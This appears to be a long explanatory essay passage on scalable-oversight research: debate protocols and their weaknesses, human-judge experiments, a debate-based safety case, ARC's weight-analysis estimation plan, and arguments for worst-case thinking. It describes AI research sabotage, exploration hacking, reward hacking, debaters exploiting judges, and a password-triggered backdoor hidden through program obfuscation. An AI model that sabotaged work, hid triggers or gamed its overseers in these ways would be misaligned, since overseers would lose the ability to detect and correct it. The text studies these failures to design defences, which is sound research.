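Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true, but he gives the original claim no chance because he also says that exactly one sub-claim is false. If Alice picks a sub-claim at random and bets that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so she gains nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

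But Bob can give the same reply to a true claim. If all ten sub-claims are true and the claim needs every one of them, his 90 percent estimate for each is off by only 10 percentage points, yet his verdict on the whole claim is completely wrong. If the next level has the same structure, he can shrink the error by another factor of ten. After a few such levels, the error is too small for Alice to win much by exposing it.

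The theorem excludes such arguments with a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is rho) if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of coming out wrong, the conclusion comes out wrong with a probability of at most ρ·ε. For ten sub-claims that must all hold, ρ is 10. If instead the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, Bob can overturn the majority only by rejecting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. So ρ is about 4, however many studies there are. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each sub-claim taken separately.)

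Suppose the debate has d levels of sub-claims. If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If she is right about only a share s of the questions, some Bob can hold her average to

s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η (eta) shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. This second half doesn't need stability. An honest Alice with an unstable argument may therefore lose a debate that she deserved to win, but a dishonest one can't profit from instability on average.

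The reward for honesty is small. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, Alice earns at least 1/4,096 if she is always right, and at most nine tenths of that, plus η, if she is right 90 percent of the time. Developers would need a great many debates to measure the difference. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat as a small constant. Ten sub-claims give a factor of about a billion, and considering 99 studies at once would give a factor of about 10⁸⁹.

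Their guarantee holds on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to find a good reply to her current strategy.

### How delicate an argument can be

Some of the same researchers have since found a protocol that works on every question and requires even less of Bob (Li, Xun and colleagues, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026). Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If it would take too few mistakes to change the conclusion, Bob points this out and Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there.

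If Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support her when the majority doesn't, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support. Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking one of those papers at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single mistake would reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol doesn't let her make the second kind of argument.

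Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions give him a 99 percent chance of catching it. A full search with 99 sub-claims at each level would need about 9.5 billion checks (99⁵). Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues meet the worst-case standard for the same class of problems as Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who had believed an average-case analysis was necessary.

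They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can draw on human judgement only by asking people questions. An argument that splits every claim into two halves, both necessary, has ρ = 2, so after twenty levels ρᵈ is 1,048,576. The argument with one hidden flaw has that many steps, and even the best protocol would have to check a large share of them. The repairs protect people from obfuscated arguments by rejecting them, but they also reject every honest argument that is equally delicate.

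How serious this limitation is depends on which arguments people need. Conclusions that rest on many separate studies are often stable. A mathematical proof usually isn't, because one false step can ruin it, but debaters could give the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker such as Lean, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. It is harder to see how to handle an argument that a large program is secure when one bad line could make the program insecure and nobody can state the whole argument formally.

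### Mistakes that people share

All of these protocols treat the final human judgement as the truth. If people err at random, like the overseer in the off-switch game, asking more people is enough to correct for the errors. Suppose people get 1 percent of the final questions wrong. In 4,700 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 47 by mistake, while a liar whom Bob catches once in 1,024 debates would lose about 51, so the two would be hard to tell apart. If five people answer each question independently and the majority decides, the expected number of mistakes falls to about 0.05.

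Adding more people doesn't help when they tend to make the same mistake. If each person has a 60 percent chance of being misled by a question, the majority in a group of 101 will be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for cases where people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which. Bob, one of the two debaters, may choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the human answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up even if that fraction of the human answers is wrong.

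It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are right. They may be right about 99 percent of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters may steer them almost entirely towards the other 1 percent. This is another case of adversarial selection, in which debaters select the questions that people get wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but Irving notes that the error rate on those questions is still an assumption.

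A commenter worries that the rule could also defeat true claims. If a million questions could come up and only ten of them bear on Alice's claim, Bob's 1 percent allowance covers 10,000 questions, so he can overwrite all ten. One reply suggests raising the allowance, ε, until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it slightly. This would set ε near the largest value that still allows useful work, which may be less than safety requires.

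### Experiments with real judges and debaters

In October 2026 two groups published tests of the assumption that the judge is reliable. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read one debate each about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The researchers assigned these devices equally often to the correct and incorrect sides. On average, the devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

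Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rhetorical device changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would also select for the devices that work.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific topics. Across five experiments, 507 human judges chose between a true statement and a false one. Debate raised the accuracy of single judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas an exchange with one adviser who argued for a fixed answer didn't help. With weighted voting among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to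 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate clearly helped the people, yet individual judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. They were far from infallible, but they also had a different task from the judge in the theorems, who settles one small step at the end of a long chain. These judges had to weigh the whole debate after three statements from each side. Neither experiment measured how often people are wrong about the small steps.

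Other experiments test how much the gap in skill between debaters and judge matters. In the PSPACE theorem, the gap doesn't matter as long as the judge handles the last step correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared four oversight games at equal gaps in skill. Debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

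The theorems also assume that training finds good strategies and that debaters can't benefit from fooling the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a strong model through debate, using the verdicts of a weaker model whose weights stayed fixed. The strong model exploited errors in its reward less than a model trained with ordinary AI feedback. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

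### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends out a paper. The company then resets the datacentre and uses the paper only if it passes every debate in a series.

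The argument has four parts. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Good play means only a small fraction of its answers are wrong. Continued training during use keeps this fraction small. The setting can tolerate a few errors.

Developers would need evidence for what the theorems assume. For the first part, they must rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to do this. The second part requires stable arguments and human judges without serious shared errors. It also has a gap because prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. Alice could use a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense elsewhere, and a person who judges only one sub-claim wouldn't notice.

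The last part relies on an average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1 percent of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, at least ten occur in about one in nine million runs. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and badly at every step of the next has the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining to keep the error rate from rising during a run, but retraining can correct only errors that the debates catch.

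Those errors may not be the important ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that when optimization rewards research that passes human review, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Its forum version adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Five experiments that share a faulty dataset can look like five separate reasons to trust a conclusion, even though discovering the fault would remove all five. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system, while engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce risks throughout a system's life.

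Buhl and colleagues say their argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they limit it to settings where a few mistakes can't do great harm.

The PSPACE theorem still holds, but obfuscated arguments show that we can't use it to infer what debaters with limited computing power can settle. For these debaters, the claim now covers only arguments that they can write out in full or that a few mistakes can't overturn. The proposal needs a further change to handle errors that people share, and nobody has yet shown that people answer correctly often enough when skilled debaters choose the questions.

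## Predicting a network's failures from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes its work on analysing a network's weights will require less of human judges than debate does. ARC plans to calculate how often the network would do something catastrophic, then train it until that figure is acceptably small. The plan grew out of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Developers usually estimate a network's failure rate by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting the failures. If a network fails once in a billion inputs, developers learn almost nothing about that rate from a million clean runs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how analyzing the network could help. Suppose a catastrophe needs three conditions, each true for one input in a million, and analysis of the network's structure shows that they are independent.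 About three million samples are enough to estimate the three rates, and multiplying them gives a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ samples to measure directly.

In the full plan, as the network trains, software records the structure that training adds to the weights. An estimator uses this record, the weights, and a description of the likely inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers then adjust the weights to lower that probability. Nobody has to understand the record, which may be as large as the network.

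### Two ways to count prime factors

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about how a computation works. ARC has no exact definition of the term, but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

Its example concerns the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all these numbers. An average of 0 would mean that exactly half have an even number of prime factors.

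A sampling estimator checks m numbers at random and returns

(1/m) × the sum of λ over the checked numbers.

The mechanistic estimator starts from two assumptions, that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number is no guide to its value at another. The estimate therefore begins at 0, and each check only replaces one unknown term with a known one. After m checks, the estimator returns

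(1/2³⁰) × the sum of λ over the checked numbers.

Suppose 520 of 1,000 checked numbers have an even number of prime factors, so λ sums to 520 − 480 = 40. Sampling then estimates the average as 0.04, while the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like coin tosses, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of 0, and the sampling estimate is about a thousand times further off than the mechanistic one.

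But if 60 percent of the numbers had an even number of prime factors, the true average would be 0.2. Sampling would give an estimate close to that, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near 0 until someone supplied a reason for the surplus. ARC accepts that a mechanistic estimator can be very inaccurate when its assumptions are false, but claims that there is always an argument that explains the failure and that the estimator could use as advice.

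### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

In a footnote to the example, ARC says that mathematicians can prove the first assumption and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

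The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the running total of λ, a result that *A Variant of Liouville's Lambda Function* credits to Landau. For every ε above 0, the total λ(1) + … + λ(n) grows no faster than n^(1/2+ε). Coin tosses would give a total of about this size. Squaring the total shows what this means for pairs of numbers. Each λ(i)² is 1, so

(λ(1) + … + λ(n))² = n + the sum of λ(i)·λ(j) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

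If the left side is barely larger than n, the products on the right must nearly cancel. The proof therefore shows that λ is uncorrelated on average over all pairs. For large n, this is enough for the mechanistic estimator, whose error is the sum of the unchecked terms divided by n.

It doesn't settle whether particular pairs of values, such as those at each number and the next, are uncorrelated. That is part of a separate conjecture by Chowla, which *An averaged form of Chowla's conjecture* (Matomäki, Radziwiłł and Tao, 2015) described as unproven for any two or more shifted copies of λ. *The Logarithmically Averaged Chowla and Elliott Conjectures for Two-Point Correlations* (Tao, 2016) proved the two-copy case, but only for an average that gives large numbers less weight. Mangerel has shown that the two kinds of randomness differ by constructing a function similar to λ whose correlations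 all vanish in Chowla's sense, although its running total is larger than coin tosses would give. ARC's footnote is therefore right about the total but too strong if "uncorrelated" is meant to cover every pattern among the values.

Even the total doesn't behave quite like a total of coin tosses. From 2 up to 906,150,256 it never rises above zero, and a total of fair coin tosses would stay on one side of zero that long only about once in 38,000 attempts. Number theorists can explain this by a small negative bias, which averages about 0.7√n. An estimator could use that bias as advice.

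### Matching sampling on average

ARC's matching sampling principle says that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its average-case form, it concerns networks with random weights. Let M(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. For every network architecture, there should be a mechanistic estimator G such that, for any error tolerance ε,

E_θ[(G(θ, ε) − E_x[M(θ, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_θ[Var_x M(θ, x)],

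and G should take no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times. The right side is the squared error that 1/ε² samples would give. For ε = 0.01, the estimator has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In these simple networks, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to every resulting number. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

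If the input to a single ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network, a layer's outputs are neither normal nor independent, so the method tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal.

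1. Start with the cumulants of the input, whose distribution is given.
2. Use the weights to calculate how the matrix multiplication changes them.
3. Approximate the fixed function with a polynomial and calculate the new cumulants, keeping those up to some order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the mean of the final output.

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic method matches sampling once the network is wide enough. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly beats sampling by a factor of n if the tolerance is small. The proofs require the fixed function to be a polynomial, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments.

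At a width of 256, the compact version beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other overheads.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. In one test, Wu and colleagues used a mechanistic method to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling that many times is worse than always guessing zero if the event is rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer.

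They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. This seriously limits how much the result supports ARC's plan.

### A reason for every coincidence

Trained weights are far from random, so an estimator for trained networks needs advice. ARC expects suitable advice to exist because of the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that there is a reason for anything that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence.

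Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without losing information. It concerns circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits and never turn an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand should therefore do so, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. According to the conjecture, every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check, and the same program rejects every purported explanation for 99 percent of random circuits.

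Not every oddity counts as a coincidence. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, explains that ten bits can specify any one of about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten will happen for no reason.

The principle requires only a short reason to expect a fact, which can be much weaker than a proof, so the length of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the comparison with coin tosses had given mathematicians a short reason to expect the hypothesis to be true long before anyone had a proof.

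David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, offers a better candidate for an exception. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it to be true. Matolcsi calls this an awkward commitment for an alignment plan.

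### Hiding a password in the weights

Even if every coincidence has an explanation, people may be unable to find it. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell their scrambled versions apart.

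Consider three programs of the same length.

- Program A never misbehaves.
- Program B misbehaves if a public formula turns its input into a certain number y. The formula turns 128 bits into 256, and y is a random 256-bit number, so almost certainly no input produces it.
- Program C is the same as B, except that its author chose y by applying the formula to a secret password.

A and B behave identically, so their scrambled versions look alike. B and C differ only in where y came from, and nobody can tell a good formula's outputs from random numbers. So nobody can distinguish scrambled A from scrambled C, even though C misbehaves whenever it receives the password. A network can carry out the same computation as C, so somebody could hide the same behaviour in its weights.

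An inspector could still run scrambled C on random inputs, but would never find the password by chance. So obfuscation takes away the advantage over sampling that ARC needs for rare events. ARC accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

ARC would also struggle to answer that the cryptographers may be wrong. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues show how to build this kind of obfuscation from reversible circuits, assuming that long random circuits of this kind are hard to tell from truly random scrambling. ARC relies on a similar assumption when it calls its circuit property an outrageous coincidence. Hilton says that if such circuits weren't random enough for the property to be such a coincidence, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

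The counterexample does not refute the no-coincidence principle itself. An explanation of scrambled C could consist of the original program, the password and the random choices made during scrambling. Anyone who had these could repeat the scrambling and check that the result matched. The author could write this explanation down at once, but an outsider with only the scrambled program could not recover it.

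### Watching the network train

ARC responds by building the explanation while the network is being trained. In the "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle, every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that receives the same random choices, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and adds to the explanation as training adds structure to the weights. ARC would consider doubling the cost of training a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

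An explanation could help the estimator merely by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires that a single explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, let the estimator answer randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC requires accuracy only on average over those questions, because a question could contain an arbitrary program, and it would be unreasonable to expect the estimator to predict the output of the worst possible program without advice.

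ARC also hopes to turn worst-case networks into average-case ones. For example, the weights of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, would be extremely unlikely as a random draw, but they are a typical result of running a short learning program with a random seed. If an explanation describes the process that produced a network, the remaining details may look random enough for methods like cumulant propagation. Rerunning AlphaZero's training would take too long, so ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

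### Is this a repair or a lower standard?

Watching the training repairs the method by giving it information that the finished weights don't contain. The author of C can't hide a password from someone who watches it being put in. But the repair doesn't cover networks without a record of their training. Matolcsi gives the example of a company that only does further training on an old base model. He thinks this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

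The principle's wording leaves another gap. Under the principle, every training procedure has some explaining procedure, but that explaining procedure could have a secret built into it. If an attacker put obfuscated code into the training data, a suitable explaining procedure might exist that only the attacker could write.

The accuracy requirement, by contrast, is a lower standard, because it is an average over the random seeds used in training. Suppose nearly every seed produces a network that fails once in a thousand runs, and the estimator must be as accurate as 10,000 samples. The allowed mean squared error is then about 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million. If one seed in twenty million produces a network that always fails, and the estimator gives it a failure rate of zero, this adds only half the allowed error. Ordinary sampling would expose that network immediately, so developers should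 use both methods, although sampling would also miss a network that failed only on inputs nobody tried.

Averaging over seeds is reasonable if the seed is chosen at random. In the last step of ARC's plan, however, developers train the network against the estimate, and this training favours weights whose failures the estimator misses. The explanation must also stay accurate under this adversarial selection, and nobody has proved that it can.

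### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi worries mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training data. No analysis of the weights can derive that from anything more basic, so ARC has to accept some facts as given. But if ARC may also accept that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation is useless. He saw no principled way to decide which facts ARC may accept.

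He also doubted that a search for explanations would prioritize the right ones. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it found any deception.

Explanations that refer to goals raise a third difficulty. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. By the same reasoning, they would expect a capable AI guarding a diamond to make the cameras show a diamond, but the cameras would also show one if the AI had tampered with them.

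In 2025 a colleague at ARC agreed that the first problem was unavoidable for any realistic use, since developers train models on real data. By 2026 ARC had adopted the bolder goal of explaining everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. ARC takes only facts about outside data as given, and prefers simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

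ARC also no longer expects to have to ration its explanations as Matolcsi feared. One explanation, roughly as large as the network, should cover all the structure the network learned, and the estimator can work out finer details when it has more computing time. ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to include. It also concedes that even an aligned AI might build an unaligned successor, and it doesn't promise to prevent this.

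These replies make the plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious. Matolcsi had put its chance of success at about 0 percent, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. Successfully explaining even a small trained network would be evidence against his estimate. ARC has a collection of such networks, called AlgZoo, trained on tasks like finding the second-largest number in a list, and one of them has only 432 weights. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

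### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he has come back to lead the organization despite these difficulties. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Methods break down, in his sense, when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. People might still avoid a takeover by finding new methods or agreeing not to build such systems. He also sees danger in the other 70 to 80 percent of cases, because developers could apply workable methods badly.

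One commenter objected that existing methods don't align even today's models, so it makes little sense to ask whether those methods will scale. Christiano replied that today's models won't take over, and that developers could push the existing methods much harder than they do.

He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If both bets are right, developers could use an estimator to calculate the probability that something would look terribly wrong if people investigated. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, but the method would still miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

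He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

His second bet is also the one the obfuscation counterexample puts at risk. The counterexample rules out any worst-case guarantee based on finished weights alone, so ARC had to add a record of training to its plan. The success of that repair depends on whether software can build an explanation about as fast as training builds the network.

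## Should a proposal have to survive the worst case?

Christiano rejects a training method after one plausible failure story, while ARC now asks its estimators to be accurate only on average. People assume the worst case for different reasons, and how much a single counterexample should count depends on the reason. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes these reasons by how each person should respond when a critic calls a scenario far-fetched.

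### Five reasons to assume the worst

The most familiar reason to require a proposal to survive the worst case is that something is searching for that case. If a critic objected that the harmful action is strange, Shlegeris would agree, but answer that a powerful search is selecting for strange actions of that kind. To change his mind, the critic has to show that there is no such search, or that the bad actions don't exist or are too hard to find.

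Someone may instead believe that nearly every network that training could find is dangerous. They would then deny that the counterexample is far-fetched, since a dangerous network would be the normal result. In that case, the two sides should argue about what training usually produces.

A researcher may also want a solution that works in general. The inventors of public-key encryption asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. A method that works against that eavesdropper also works against one who reads only some messages, so the inventors didn't need to believe that anyone was reading them all. Similarly, a researcher can want an alignment proposal to handle a scenario they think is unlikely, unless assuming that scenario makes the problem impossible.

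A proposal should sometimes have to survive the worst case. Nobody can guarantee accurate forecasts if the future could be anything, but a more modest goal may still be achievable. For example, if a forecaster has 100 advisers and 10,000 yes-or-no questions to answer, a known randomized rule makes, on average, at most about 152 more mistakes than the best adviser, whatever the answers turn out to be. Christiano's goal of avoiding only egregious misalignment is similarly modest, but nobody knows whether it is modest enough to be achievable in the worst case.

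The fourth reason concerns where work does the most good. Suppose the probability of success is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)),

where a is progress in alignment and d is the difficulty of the problem. A little more progress raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent. The same work therefore helps about 25 times as much in the middle. An optimist should study cases that are worse than expected, but a pessimist should study cases that are better than expected, so this reason does not always favour assuming the worst.

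Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team that labels an AI system's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible as this one, and that some people should work on preventing them even though each is unlikely.

The researcher Mary Phuong suggested sorting the reasons under two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to work on the cases where they do. The encryption example belongs under the second. Such a counterexample shows that the research isn't finished, but not that the method would probably fail in use. Christiano's rejection of human feedback is largely of this kind, since he was far from certain that the camera story would come true.

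### When 1 percent is enough

Suppose that 1 percent of the networks training could produce are dangerous. If training picks one at random, the risk is 1 percent. If a hostile search examines 1,000 random networks and picks a dangerous one if there are any, the risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 percent. Cutting the dangerous share to 0.1 percent reduces the risk from a random pick tenfold, but the search still finds a dangerous network about 63 percent of the time.

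Real training can fall between these two cases. Gradient descent has no hostile aim, but it favours networks that score well, and dangerous networks may score better than safe ones. If training is w times as likely to pick any given dangerous network as any given safe one, the risk is

0.01w/(0.01w + 0.99).

This is 1 percent for w = 1, about 50 percent for w = 100 and about 99 percent for w = 10,000. Anyone who argues that training isn't designed to harm people still has to show that w is small. Mislabelled training data, as in the vault example, could make it large.

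*Optimization Amplifies* uses an arithmetic puzzle to show how much "very unlikely" and "impossible" can differ. The number 82,000 has only 0s and 1s as digits when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. A mathematician would call it an open question whether any number above 1 has this property in base 6 as well, while a scientist would say that clearly none does, because it is so unlikely.

The number 82,000 was also an unlikely exception. There are 128 eight-digit numbers in base 5 that contain only 0s and 1s. If their digits in bases 3 and 4 were random, the expected number with only 0s and 1s in those bases too would be about 0.009. Yet 82,000 has only 0s and 1s in all three bases. Such an estimate is good enough for someone who picks numbers at random, but not for someone whose plan fails if a determined searcher finds an exception.

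### A ladder of standards

A commenter on *My research methodology* arranged the possible standards in five steps. The last column of the table below adds what each standard implies for a single counterexample.

| Standard | When people may be satisfied | Effect of one counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | They can tell a story about how the method works | None, unless it spoils the story |
| Typical-case | They have tried hard to find failures, and failure still isn't the most likely outcome | Rules out the method only if it makes failure the most likely outcome |
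| Worst-case | They have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure | Rules out the method if it is plausible |
| Ordinary paranoia | They can't think of a failure that is logically and physically possible | Rules out the method if it is possible at all |
| Security mindset | They also have a written argument for safety, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true | Rules out the method, and having found none is not enough |

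The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first step, and the better ones to stop at the second. The second step is a weaker standard than it sounds, since a method with a 30 percent chance of disaster would pass it.

Christiano replied that the third and fourth steps differ only in degree, because "plausible" covers a range. He was content if the best remaining failure story became less plausible over time. He saw the fifth step as a more distant stopping point and expected experiments to replace more of the theory on the way there.

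The names of the top two steps come from MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a computer security professional and a philanthropist. Password files illustrate the difference between the two steps. Someone who fears that a thief will steal the file might add a defence by encrypting it, but would then have to protect the key. A designer can instead remove the need for a secret key by storing only a scrambled version of each password and comparing it with a scrambled version of whatever the user types. A thief who takes the whole file still has to guess the passwords.

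*Security mindset*, a short reference page, calls for an argument that reaches a meaningful guarantee from as few assumptions as possible, each very certain. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* adds a safety margin, which is the number of assumptions that can fail with at least one argument still left. Suppose a plan has three assumptions and three arguments for its safety, each relying on a different pair. Any one assumption can fail and still leave one argument, so the margin is 1. If each assumption has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, a single argument holds with probability 81 percent, but at least one of the three holds with probability 97 percent.

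A counterexample to one assumption reduces this margin without ruling out the plan. Demski warns that people can inflate the margin by counting arguments they don't find convincing. For AI, he would be pleased to have even one argument he was confident in, which would give a margin of zero.

### Does the builder-breaker method drive people away from simple ideas?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, responded to Demski's essay by arguing that the method makes people give up simple proposals because of speculative dangers. After enough rounds, he wrote, they are "exploring a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the real problem.

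In Turner's example, developers first train a network to predict and imitate data, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. A breaker objects that the network may learn to pursue the reward itself. Turner conjectures that at this stage the network won't represent its own training in much detail. If the first updates strengthen a concept of diamonds, the network soon gets its reward by using that concept, and further training is unlikely to build up a different motive.

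He grants that this argument may fail. But developers could study the question now by finding the concepts that a network's decisions depend on and watching how reward training changes those concepts. He complains that people who use builder-breaker arguments too often conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when they should ask which training settings would make the danger real. If developers had to commit to a scheme tomorrow, they should add up the current probabilities. If they have time to learn more, a large uncertainty is a reason to run experiments that can reduce it.

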